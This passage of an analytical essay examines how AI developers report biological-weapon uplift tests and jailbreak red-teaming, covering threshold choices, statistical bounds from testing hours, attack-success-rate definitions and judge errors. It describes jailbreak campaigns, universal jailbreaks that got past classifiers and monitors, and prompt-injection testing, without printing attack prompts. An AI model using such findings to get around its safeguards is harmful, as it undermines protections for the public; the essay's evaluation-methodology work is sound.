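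The 2.8 cut-off was attainable, but reaching it depends heavily on the control group's score. If those 8 to 10 people had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have given a ratio of 2.86, above the cut-off. Anthropic allowed for this kind of sensitivity when it treated a result just below the cut-off as inconclusive.

The section on the trial also doesn't specify whether the "±" figures are standard deviations or standard errors, which matters most for the reassuring verdict on Sonnet 4. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for Sonnet 4's uplift runs from about 6 to 28 points, so the model clearly helped. If they are standard errors, the interval runs from about −16 to +50 points, and the trial establishes very little. Anthropic also tested an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the final model. The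 company planned more tests but did not expect them to change its decision.

Every participant's plan had at least one critical failure, with or without a model's help. If Anthropic had counted only plans free of such failures, all three groups would have scored zero and it could have reported no uplift. Anthropic instead used a graded rubric, on which Opus 4 more than doubled the average score. Both measures are reasonable, because a plan with a fatal flaw won't produce a weapon, but someone with most of a good plan may need only a little more help.

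### Missing explanations

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its threshold for High capability. This is weaker than a claim of no meaningful uplift, because it would be true whether OpenAI had found nothing worrying or had found a lot that was worrying but fell short of proof. The ambiguity had limited consequences because OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High anyway and switched on the matching safeguards. If OpenAI had used the same statement to justify leaving them off, it would have been requiring proof of danger before taking precautions.

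In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) argued that more figures alone would not solve this kind of problem. Developers were already publishing plenty of test results in early 2025, but they rarely explained why those results showed that a model was safe. For example, OpenAI said that its o3 model was on the verge of being able to help novices make known biological threats. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did so well on the first that the test was close to useless, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why, given these results, o3 could not yet help novices in this way.

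Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" get people through the hardest stages of making a weapon. The company mentioned open-ended red teaming but published only the scores from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether Google DeepMind thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it was safe even if it was stronger.

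Stein-Perlman faulted Anthropic for not identifying which of its many tests determined its conclusion about Sonnet 4, and called two of its thresholds absurd. One was in the uplift trial, and the other was in a set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Anthropic would become concerned if a model did at least as well as experts on more than 80% of those questions. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, which Anthropic called "well below the threshold of concern". But a model exactly as good as the experts would presumably win about half the time, as Opus 4 did, so a model would have to be much better than the experts to reach the threshold. Anthropic did warn that human grading made this test unreliable.

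A second criticism is that developers get less out of their models than a determined user would. Outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better tools and prompts, and in one set the success rate rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman adds that the model was not dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its tests were flawed. Stein-Perlman most wanted companies to explain how they interpret their results and what result would change their minds, a demand also found in the reporting standard STREAM.

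One commenter on the essay defended high thresholds, arguing that a model can beat experts on current tests and still be of little use in practice, because the tests don't require it to remember and learn over a long project. Anthropic gives a similar reason for caution about its own trial when it calls written plans a weak proxy. If this is right, it answers the charge that the thresholds are too high, but developers still need to explain them. The commenter agreed that Anthropic's lack of transparency about its reasoning was a problem.

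### From known weapons to new ones

By 2026, Anthropic no longer made the negative claim about known weapons for its strongest models. In the summary of its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities and could "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background make such a weapon. In the detailed sections, however, Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, treats recent models as past it out of caution, and concludes that this one "may" cross it. The summary leaves out some of this uncertainty, which makes the model sound more dangerous than the detailed sections do.

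Anthropic still uses softer language for less capable models. Its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the model's uplift as "limited" for people who otherwise could not develop such weapons. Anthropic expresses some uncertainty about this, but "limited" has the same gaps as "no meaningful uplift".

For the strongest models, the negative claim is now about CB-2, a threshold whose definition has changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a policy-tracking website, records that the threshold used to focus on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and now requires that the model could replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but its *Risk Report* (2026) lists it as an "updated threshold". Helping a team is easier than replacing its best member, so a model could meet the old threshold without meeting the new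 one. Mythos 5, which Anthropic thought could significantly help well-resourced attackers, might be an example.

Anthropic called its decision that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The card for Mythos 5.1 describes the evidence at length, and the automated tests give little support to the negative conclusion. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. Another test asked it to predict how RNA sequences would perform and to design better ones. Its average result was above the 75th percentile of 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field, and its prediction result was above the 90th. Anthropic regards such tests as necessary but insufficient. They also tend to become too easy for models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure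 the risk* found that most public multiple-choice tests in this area had rapidly saturated, with models scoring well above experts.

The argument against CB-2 therefore depends mostly on what people saw while working with the model. Anthropic lists four disqualifying weaknesses. Mythos 5.1 rarely came up with new ideas and kept returning to the same design. It accepted whatever framing the user gave it and was too optimistic until challenged. It sometimes misrepresented the findings of papers it cited. It also misjudged how specific a laboratory plan needed to be, and gave estimates without warning that they were uncertain. Reviewers found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and dose figures that were guesses.

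This is a better argument than a bare verdict because each weakness bears on the definition of CB-2. For example, someone who needs a specialist to catch the model's mistakes has not replaced the specialist. The argument also suggests that a model without these weaknesses could change Anthropic's mind. But Anthropic doesn't say how often the weaknesses occurred or how rare they would have to become to change its conclusion. It suspects they were somewhat worse in the version its red teamers used than in the final model, and says this modestly reduces its confidence.

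The crop-disease exercise points the other way. Five teams used the model, two that included specialists in plant disease and three made up of general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic and the group that ran the exercise concluded that generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise, although specialists kept a modest edge. If so, the model had done some of what CB-2 describes, in a harmless field. But five teams are too few to show that specialists and generalists did equally well, just as ten people per group are too few to show that a model gives no uplift. The exercise also had no team working without the model for comparison.

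An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but objects that the decision depends too much on the subjective views of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three for chemistry. Those three also disagreed sharply in their ratings. The review also suggests that the RNA test may have understated the model's ability. It estimates that the human participants had 2 to 10 times more resources than the model, whose million-token budget would cost about $50.

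Three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic applied the same reasoning to Claude Opus 5.5. The new model differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on "several" of the disqualifying weaknesses, so it also fell short of CB-2. The word "several" leaves open whether it had improved on the rest. A yes-or-no threshold makes such partial progress easy to miss, even though Anthropic already restricts these models more tightly than CB-1 alone would require. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the two thresholds and adding warning levels between them, each tied to how far a model reduces the bottlenecks in making a weapon.

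## What the number of testers and hours shows

A report that red teamers found no successful attack means little unless readers know how hard they looked. If the report gives the number of testers and hours, readers can estimate how much danger the search ruled out, which is usually less than "found nothing" suggests.

### What an empty search rules out

The estimate starts from a simple model in which successful attacks turn up at random, at a constant average rate r for each hour that a tester works. The probability of finding none in T hours is then:

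P(none) = e^(−rT)

The chance of finding no successes falls to 5% when rT is about 3, so if the true rate r were above 3/T, more than 95% of searches of length T would find at least one. When a search finds none, 3/T is the 95% upper bound on the rate. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

If a tester works for 40 hours and finds nothing, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/40, or 0.075 per hour, so the model could still yield about one success every 13 hours. After 300 hours without a success, the bound falls to one every 100 hours. These bounds are the highest rates that fit the results reasonably well. The true rate could be much lower, or zero.

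Attackers can have far more time than testers. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post by the company, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it within a week. If attackers spend 3,000 hours on a released model, the 40-hour test is consistent with up to 225 successes, and the 300-hour test with up to 30.

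To bring this number down to one, the developer would need 9,000 hours without a success, three times as many as the attackers spend. Even then, if the true rate were at the bound, the attackers would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Cutting that chance to 5% would take about 175,000 hours without a success, 35 times the total OpenAI reported for GPT-5. A few hundred hours without a success can show that a model is not easy to break, but not that a large population of attackers will fail. With a universal jailbreak, one success may be enough, because the person who finds it can reuse it and pass it on.

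### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

Anthropic has published the hours spent alongside the results for several tests of its input and output classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, a bounty programme that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants were given ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To win the full amount, they needed one method that got detailed answers to all ten, and nobody found one.

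Anthropic invited 405 people but estimates that only 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. The headline figure for testing time is "over 3,000" hours. Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs calibrated against participants' own reports. Their average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and they warn that relying on self-reports may have made it too high. The average estimate works out to about 26 hours per active tester, whereas dividing 3,000 hours by all 405 people invited gives about seven.

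With no success in 4,720 hours, the upper bound on the rate is about one universal jailbreak every 1,570 hours. At the low end of the interval, it is one every 1,080 hours. Either would be a strong result, but both depend on what counts as a success. Nine of the 113 submitted reports answered more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Counting those as successes would give one about every 520 hours. Another report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a fault in how it had deployed the system and did not count it against the classifiers. Excluding it was fair for a study of classifiers, but an attacker could still have used the fault.

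The 4,720 hours of human effort also apply only to the prototype that people attacked. That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to release. Anthropic then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and tested it with automated attacks.

The public challenge that followed had eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a method Anthropic considered borderline.

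Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a newer design that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over an estimated 1,736 hours, red teamers found one "high-risk vulnerability", which took 30 hours to find. The paper uses this term for an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They found no universal jailbreak, which bounds the rate of such jailbreaks at one every 580 hours. This bound is weaker than the one from the 2025 bounty programme because testers spent less time on the newer system, so it doesn't show that the newer system is weaker. For this reason Cunningham and colleagues compare their systems mainly by successes per attempt.

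### When the simple model fails

The public challenge shows how assuming a constant rate can mislead. If participants spread their hours evenly over the week, they had spent about 2,600 hours by the end of the fifth day, and no one had finished. The bound at that point would have been one finisher every 880 hours, or little more than one in the remaining 1,100 hours or so. Four people finished in that time. Participants may have worked more hours towards the end, especially as Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day. But people also learn a system's weaknesses as they go, so the early hours of a test may be much less productive than the later ones.

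The hours each person spends matter as well as the total. Cunningham and colleagues also tested an older classifier design, on which red teamers found four universal jailbreaks after a self-reported average of 27 hours each. On another design, the only universal jailbreak took 100 hours. If an attack takes one person 100 hours to develop, ten people who work ten hours each will probably all stop before they reach it, even though their hours also total 100.

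The testers' skill matters at least as much. Suppose 30 testers spend ten hours each on a model and find nothing, but only three of them know enough to have a realistic chance. For attackers as skilled as those three, only 30 of the 300 hours count, and the bound is one success every ten hours. Similarly, bounty hunters sent 569,000 queries to a third design in the 2026 paper without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result was accurate, but only for the kind of people who had taken part.

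Testers also repeat one another's ideas. If 300 hours contain only 60 hours' worth of different approaches, the bound is one success every 20 hours instead of every 100. Developers can reduce this repetition by letting testers share what they find, though the testers may then all follow the same lead. Nobody can calculate the overlap from the total hours, so a developer would have to describe how it organised the work.

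Differences in access can shift the bound in either direction. In the public challenge, an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker could learn this only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a live product it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weakness. Both conditions made the challenge easier than a real attack, so participants probably made more progress per hour than a real attacker would.

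Other conditions favour the attacker. A test ends on a fixed date, while a released model may be available for months. Someone who wanted to build a weapon would also keep looking for more powerful methods. Sharma and colleagues note that their red teamers had little reason to do so, because they earned the payout once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's.

### Splitting up GPT-5's 5,000 hours

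OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of work on GPT-5 by over 400 outside testers, or about 12 hours each. If all those hours had gone into one search that found nothing, the upper bound on the success rate would be one success every 1,670 hours. But the hours covered violent attacks, jailbreaks, prompt injection and biological weapons. A former police officer's 12 hours of questions about building security, for example, would not count toward a search for a biological jailbreak.

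OpenAI gives hours for only two of the separate campaigns it describes, both on biological weapons. Those two add up to about 460 hours, or 9% of the total if the total includes both.

In the larger campaign, 19 people with doctorates in biological fields spent about 380 hours over ten days trying to get dangerous help from GPT-5 through the API, the interface for software developers. They reported 46 potential jailbreaks, or one every 8.2 hours. OpenAI judged that only three contained specific information of practical use for making a weapon, or one every 127 hours, and that its monitor would have blocked all three. A developer could summarise these results as frequent success, occasional success or no success, which readers can see because OpenAI published the hours and all three counts.

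About half of the 19 testers had substantial experience red-teaming OpenAI's models, and OpenAI chose the others for their background in computational biology. OpenAI doesn't say which group found the three useful jailbreaks. If the experienced red teamers found them all, they found about one every 63 hours, assuming both groups worked equally long. That would suggest that jailbreaking skill is scarcer than knowledge of biology, which a developer would want to know before hiring the next team. The testers also used a shared channel to build on each other's findings, so the 46 reports may represent far fewer independent ideas.

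The other campaign with reported hours was run by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, which spent 80 hours over one week. It found several partial weaknesses and one possible way past the monitoring system that badly reduced the quality of the answers. It did not find a jailbreak that got high-quality output past every layer, but finding none in 80 hours is still compatible with an average rate of one every 27 hours.

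The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a jailbreak that evaded every layer of GPT-5's defences, which OpenAI said it was patching. AISI had information that ordinary attackers lack, including the monitor's design and written reasoning. OpenAI doesn't report how long AISI took, so readers can't judge how much this information helped. OpenAI says that anyone developing the jailbreak on the live service would have set off numerous flags and eventually lost their account.

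The table applies the upper bound to the tests with reported hours. The 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 if testers succeed once and 7.8 if they succeed three times.

| Test | People | Hours | Successes counted | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, biologists | 19 | 380 | 3 practically useful jailbreaks, before the monitor | One every 49 hours |
| GPT-5, FAR.AI | Not stated | 80 | No high-quality jailbreak past all layers | One every 27 hours |
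| Anthropic bounty programme, 2025 | 183 active | 4,720 (estimate) | No universal jailbreak | One every 1,570 hours |
| Anthropic public challenge, 2025 | 339 | 3,700 | 1 universal jailbreak | One every 780 hours |
| Anthropic newer classifiers, 2026 | Not stated | 1,736 (estimate) | No universal jailbreak | One every 580 hours |

The last column does not rank the systems, because the testers, targets and definitions of success all differed, and the bounds have all the weaknesses of the constant-rate model.

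### Six hours of expert work on GPT-5.5

An expert can find a jailbreak in much less time than any of these totals. AISI tested the cybersecurity safeguards of GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026 and found a universal jailbreak. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over several turns. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the attack took six hours of expert red teaming to develop.

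Six hours is much more informative than "experts found a jailbreak", because it puts the attack within a working day for someone with the right skills. But it is only one measurement, and under the constant-rate model, one success after six hours is compatible with an average time to a jailbreak of anywhere from under two hours to more than 200. OpenAI also doesn't say how many experts shared the six hours or whether AISI again had inside information.

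OpenAI updated the safeguards several times afterwards. AISI could not verify whether the final set-up worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier version of the system, and there is no matching figure for the one OpenAI released.

In the same card, OpenAI reports that other outside testers attacked the cybersecurity safeguards, and that the final configuration blocked every high-severity jailbreak OpenAI had verified from their work. For biology, it says that "sustained expert jailbreaking" could get past the model's own training, although a separate classifier caught the most important cases. OpenAI gives no hours for either, so readers can't tell whether "sustained" means longer than the six hours in the AISI result.

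### How expert time to a jailbreak has changed

Expert time is most useful as a measure when the same organisation applies it to successive models, as AISI has done. Its latest overall figures are in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, and it found weaknesses in every system it had tested.

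A ratio like this needs a starting point, since 40 times a few minutes is still less than a day. In a talk the same month, *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies (2025) said the time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. That is a factor of 42, so it may well be the same comparison. The improvement is large, but an attacker with expert skills would still need only a day.

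Davies also reported that biological misuse took five hours to unlock, while other harmful content took 10 minutes. A single average would hide this 30-fold gap, which is another reason to report hours separately for each risk. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and capability scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies credits the gains in resistance to developers' work on safeguards. A more capable new model is therefore not necessarily safer, and some developers may have made more progress than others.

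The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 came a few months later and is close to the seven hours Davies reported. This doesn't show that progress has stalled, because the GPT-5.5 result was for cybersecurity and the two tests may have differed in access and in what counted as success.

Hours of human work are also becoming a less complete measure of testing effort. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip. A single A100 would need 80 years to do that much work. GPU hours cannot be converted to tester-hours at a fixed rate, so using 700,000 as T in the 3/T formula would give a reassuring but meaningless answer.

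FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead uses money as the common unit. It estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models reliably under identical test conditions. The costs differed by a factor of more than 100. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. The search stopped at that figure, so the real cost could be $15,000 or many times more, just as a jailbreak not found in a given number of hours might take slightly longer or far longer to find.

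## What an attack success rate shows

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking jailbreaks, so 8.5% got through. Gray Swan's attacks on Astra, which hid instructions in material the model read, also succeeded at an estimated rate of 8.5%. The match is a coincidence. OpenAI ran the jailbreaks without its production safeguards and does not state how many tries each prompt got. Gray Swan attacked a version with safeguards on and counted a scenario as a successful attack if any of 15 attempts worked.

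An attack success rate means little unless the developer states which harmful requests the testers used, which attempts it counted, how many tries each request got, which version of the model they tested and with which safeguards, and who or what judged success.

### Counting attempts or counting requests

Suppose testers try each of 50 harmful requests ten times. Of the 500 attempts, 25 succeed, and these are spread over 20 requests. The success rate is 5% if it is the share of attempts that succeeded, and 40% if it is the share of requests that succeeded at least once.

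Published research often uses the second method, in spite of the name. A group of Microsoft researchers, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the usual rate is a share of the attacker's goals, not of attacks. A common version counts a request as broken if at least one of K responses succeeds:

ASR = (requests with at least one success in K tries) / (all requests)

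*The Great Pretender* (2026) defines attack success rate by how many repeated evaluations an attack prompt must pass, and notes that the rate can drop sharply as the required number rises from one to ten. A prompt that works half the time has only about a 0.1% chance of passing ten times in a row.

### How repeated tries change the rate

If each try has the same probability p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

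P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 63% chance in 100. At 0.1% per try, an attacker needs about 1,000 tries to reach 63%, which a program may be able to make easily.

A reader could easily confuse the two kinds of figure when comparing OpenAI's own results on hidden instructions with Gray Swan's. In an internal OpenAI test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, averaged per query, so 0.21% succeeded. Gray Swan's 8.5% is about 40 times higher. But 0.21% per query becomes 3.1% over 15 independent tries, so much of the gap may come from the counting rule and the rest from differences in the attacks and the set-up.

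The formula also assumes that all requests are equally hard, and they rarely are. Take 100 requests with an average success rate of 1% per try. If each has a 1% chance, about 63 of them will fail to hold after 100 tries. If one request always gets through and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but after 100 tries only that one request has been broken. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) deals with this by giving each request its own probability, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The expected rate over N tries is then:

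ASR@N = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

Here B is the beta function. With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the average success rate is again 1% per try, but most requests almost never succeed and a few succeed fairly often. The rate over 100 tries is about 22%. So a reader who has only the single-try average can't work out what a persistent attacker would achieve, even with the right formula. A developer can solve this by publishing the rate at several values of k.

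### Expert searches and fixed test sets

An expert who attacks a model by hand is searching for a weakness, and uses each failure to choose the next attempt. Suppose a tester fails 39 times and succeeds on the fortieth try, a success rate of 2.5%. The tester then tries the same method on ten more requests, and it works every time. The rate is now 11 in 50, or 22%, although the model hasn't changed and the tester has found only one weakness.

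Neither percentage estimates a user's chance of success. That chance depends on whether the user knows the method, and ranges from close to zero for someone who never thinks of it to near certainty for someone who copies it from a forum. The percentages could estimate the chance for a wider group only if the testers' attempts were a random sample of what that group would try, but experts choose attempts that look promising. The useful figures for this kind of search are how many working methods the testers found, how widely each one works, and how long it took to find.

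Chouldechova and colleagues accept this. They describe much red teaming as an "existence proof" that turns up examples of bad behaviour, and they don't think all of it can or should produce measurements. They quote Anthropic's 2024 description of red teaming as a qualitative approach that can come before automated, quantitative tests.

A fixed automated test set is closer to a sample, and its result estimates how the model would do on more prompts from the same source. The developer can test each new model with the same prompts and the same judge. The result doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed in real use, because the developer chose the prompts, often for their difficulty, and a real attacker would change a prompt that failed. Models also answer differently from one run to the next. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies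 for Assurance and Security*, caution that a rate from a single session may not be reproducible, and suggest running the test several times.

Automated attackers that adapt to the model's answers search for weaknesses as people do, but a developer can give every model the same attacker and the same number of attempts. OpenAI tested Astra this way in multi-turn conversations. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts, and OpenAI plotted the result against n.

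### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues ask when a difference between two success rates is evidence that one system is safer or one attack stronger. They use a medical trial as an analogy. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one wouldn't show that the new drug is better, however large the trial. In their view, red-team studies routinely make comparisons like this.

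They set two conditions for comparing two attack success rates. The first is conceptual coherence, which means the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing. This requires a definition of success, a population of harmful requests, a description of the attacker's knowledge and resources, and a rule for combining the results of repeated attempts. The second is measurement validity, which means each rate must accurately measure the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

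Their main example of incoherence is a study by Huang and colleagues of two attacks on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Huang's own method, which varies the model's text-generation settings, scored 0.89. An established method called GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request, scored 0.31. But Huang's method made 392 attempts at each request (eight responses at each of 49 settings), while GCG made one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

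Chouldechova and colleagues ran the experiment again with 49 responses per request at every setting. The success rate for single responses stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest "temperatures", the settings that make output most random. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed but raised the chances of others from practically zero to slightly above it, and 49 tries were enough for those to succeed at least once.

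Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than repeating the plain request. An earlier study had given 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request, but had given the plain requests only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 tries on a small Llama 2 model, at a high temperature, the success rate was 0.83. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others less than 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the 0.83 and the 0.88 aren't strictly comparable, but the earlier study had clearly compared the jailbreaks with a weak baseline.

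That earlier study also has a validity problem. Its 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. A high success rate on such prompts may only mean that the model answered reasonable questions.

Errors by the judge are harder to spot. If the true success rate is α, the rate a developer should expect to measure is:

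expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks it counts as successes. In the paper's example, two models both have a true attack success rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on one model, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the other, so it measures success rates of 0.60 and 0.46. A reader would see a 14-point gap between two equally safe models.

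For a model that is very hard to break, false positives can make up nearly all of the measured attack success rate. If the true success rate is 0.1%, with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the measured rate is about 1.1%, and more than nine-tenths of the measured successes are false positives.

Most of the paper's experiments used old open-weight models that are easy to break, so 0.83 is not a good estimate for a current commercial model, though the arithmetic applies to any model.

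### Who decides what counts as success

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the choice of judge matters. It first reviews 76 red-teaming papers, 66 of which reported attack success rates. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the classifier or model used as the judge. The review covers academic papers found in June 2025 and may miss industry reports, so it can't show how often system cards have the same gap.

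Wan and colleagues ran two attacks on two Llama models using 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used public set, which produced 2,080 responses. Eight automated judges scored the same responses: a program that looks for refusal phrases, three safety classifiers, and GPT-4o with four different sets of instructions. One of the researchers also labelled the 1,040 responses to the GCG attack by hand and found 48 successes. The table gives the GCG results for five of the judges.

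| Judge | Rate on Llama 2 | Rate on Llama 3 | Successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with written criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

Across all eight judges, the rate ran from 1.9% to 7.7%, a fourfold range on answers to the same attack. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama 2 more than twice the success rate of Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave it less than half. The human labels show almost no difference between the two models. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the moderation tool's gap was statistically significant, and it was mostly due to the tool wrongly flagging 32 Llama 3 refusals, mainly of requests about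 bombs and other weapons.

A judge can also get close to the right rate while misidentifying which attacks succeeded. Over both models, the moderation tool counted 58 successes and the human counted 48, a difference of one percentage point. But the tool missed 35 of the human's 48, and 45 of its own 58 were false alarms. A developer can catch this only by comparing individual verdicts with human ones.

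The success rate also depends on the score at which an attack counts as successful. One GPT-4o judge graded harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

Large differences between attacks remained when the judge changed. The other attack, which edits the model's internals to suppress refusals, succeeded between 66% and 97% of the time depending on the judge, and its success rate was far above GCG's under all eight. A reader who doesn't know which judge was used can therefore put some trust in a gap of 50 percentage points, but not in a gap of three.

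These results come from one annotator, English requests and two fairly old models. The annotator also had to choose a rule for cases where the model complied but gave a useless answer. For weapons and hacking, steps towards the goal counted as a successful attack even if they wouldn't work, while fake news counted only if it could plausibly cause harm. When a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then gave a recipe for sauce, the annotator marked the attack as failed.

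Other disagreements between judges are much larger. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and gave them to three open-weight models. Searching the responses for refusal phrases gave an attack success rate of 96.0%, while a language model that judged whether the answers were specific and convincing gave 2.7%. In 31 of the 50 responses the researchers reviewed, the model had just translated the request back into English.

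Repeated tries make such errors more likely, because each new response is another chance for a false alarm. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 50 plain requests 100 times each, the success rate was 100% by phrase matching and 50% by the language-model judge. They had not checked either judge against human labels, so the true figure could be lower than both. The number of tries could also change which attack looked stronger. On one model, an attack that rewrites the request led an attack based on fictional scenarios by 32 points. It trailed by 50 points after the researchers gave both attacks five responses per request and cut the rewriting attack from five searches to one.

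Testers know about these difficulties. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets. Some were unsure how to count an answer that starts with a refusal and then helps, or a prompt that works only once. Interviewees used automated judges mainly because of the volume of data. One competition, for example, had produced more than two million conversations. One interviewee said that machines can't reliably judge some answers, such as instructions for poison gas, and that these need a professional. But none of the 22 had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

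### Can a percentage mislead more than a sentence?

These findings support a serious objection to publishing success rates. Readers assume that percentages are comparable and precise, so they will rank a model with a 3% success rate above one with 6%, even if the only difference is which judge scored the attacks. A careful sentence, such as Microsoft's statement that tailored attacks on GPT-5 "may occasionally succeed", doesn't invite that mistake because readers can see that it is vague.

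Microsoft's sentence depends on the same choices as a success rate would. Before Microsoft could write "occasionally", a person or a program had to decide which conversations counted as successful attacks. If those decisions were poor, the word is as wrong as a percentage would have been, and readers are less likely to notice. The objection is therefore a good reason to publish the definition of success alongside the rate, but a weak reason to leave both out.

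Both measurement studies recommend something similar. Wan and colleagues ask researchers to state their criterion for harm, check the judge against a small sample of human labels, and report the judge's instructions, version and cutoff. Chouldechova and colleagues add that developers should report the judge's errors separately for each model. They found that published definitions were often ambiguous and that outsiders usually can't correct a flawed comparison unless the original researchers kept very detailed records.

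However, journalists and rival companies will sometimes copy the percentage without the footnote that defines it. Even a well-defined percentage is also a poor summary of an expert's manual search. A count of the findings, with a description of each, is better.

### OpenAI's refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before it published the Astra card, OpenAI announced that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its "set of cyber jailbreak evaluations", compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement did not describe the prompts or the judge, or give the number of prompts. A reader could conclude little more than that Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test OpenAI chose.

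The card supplies much of the definition. The prompts are the fixed set that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. The 95% confidence intervals are 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap. Intervals of that width suggest roughly 350 prompts, if each counted once. The card also gives results for other kinds of harm:

| Jailbreak prompts | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
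|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
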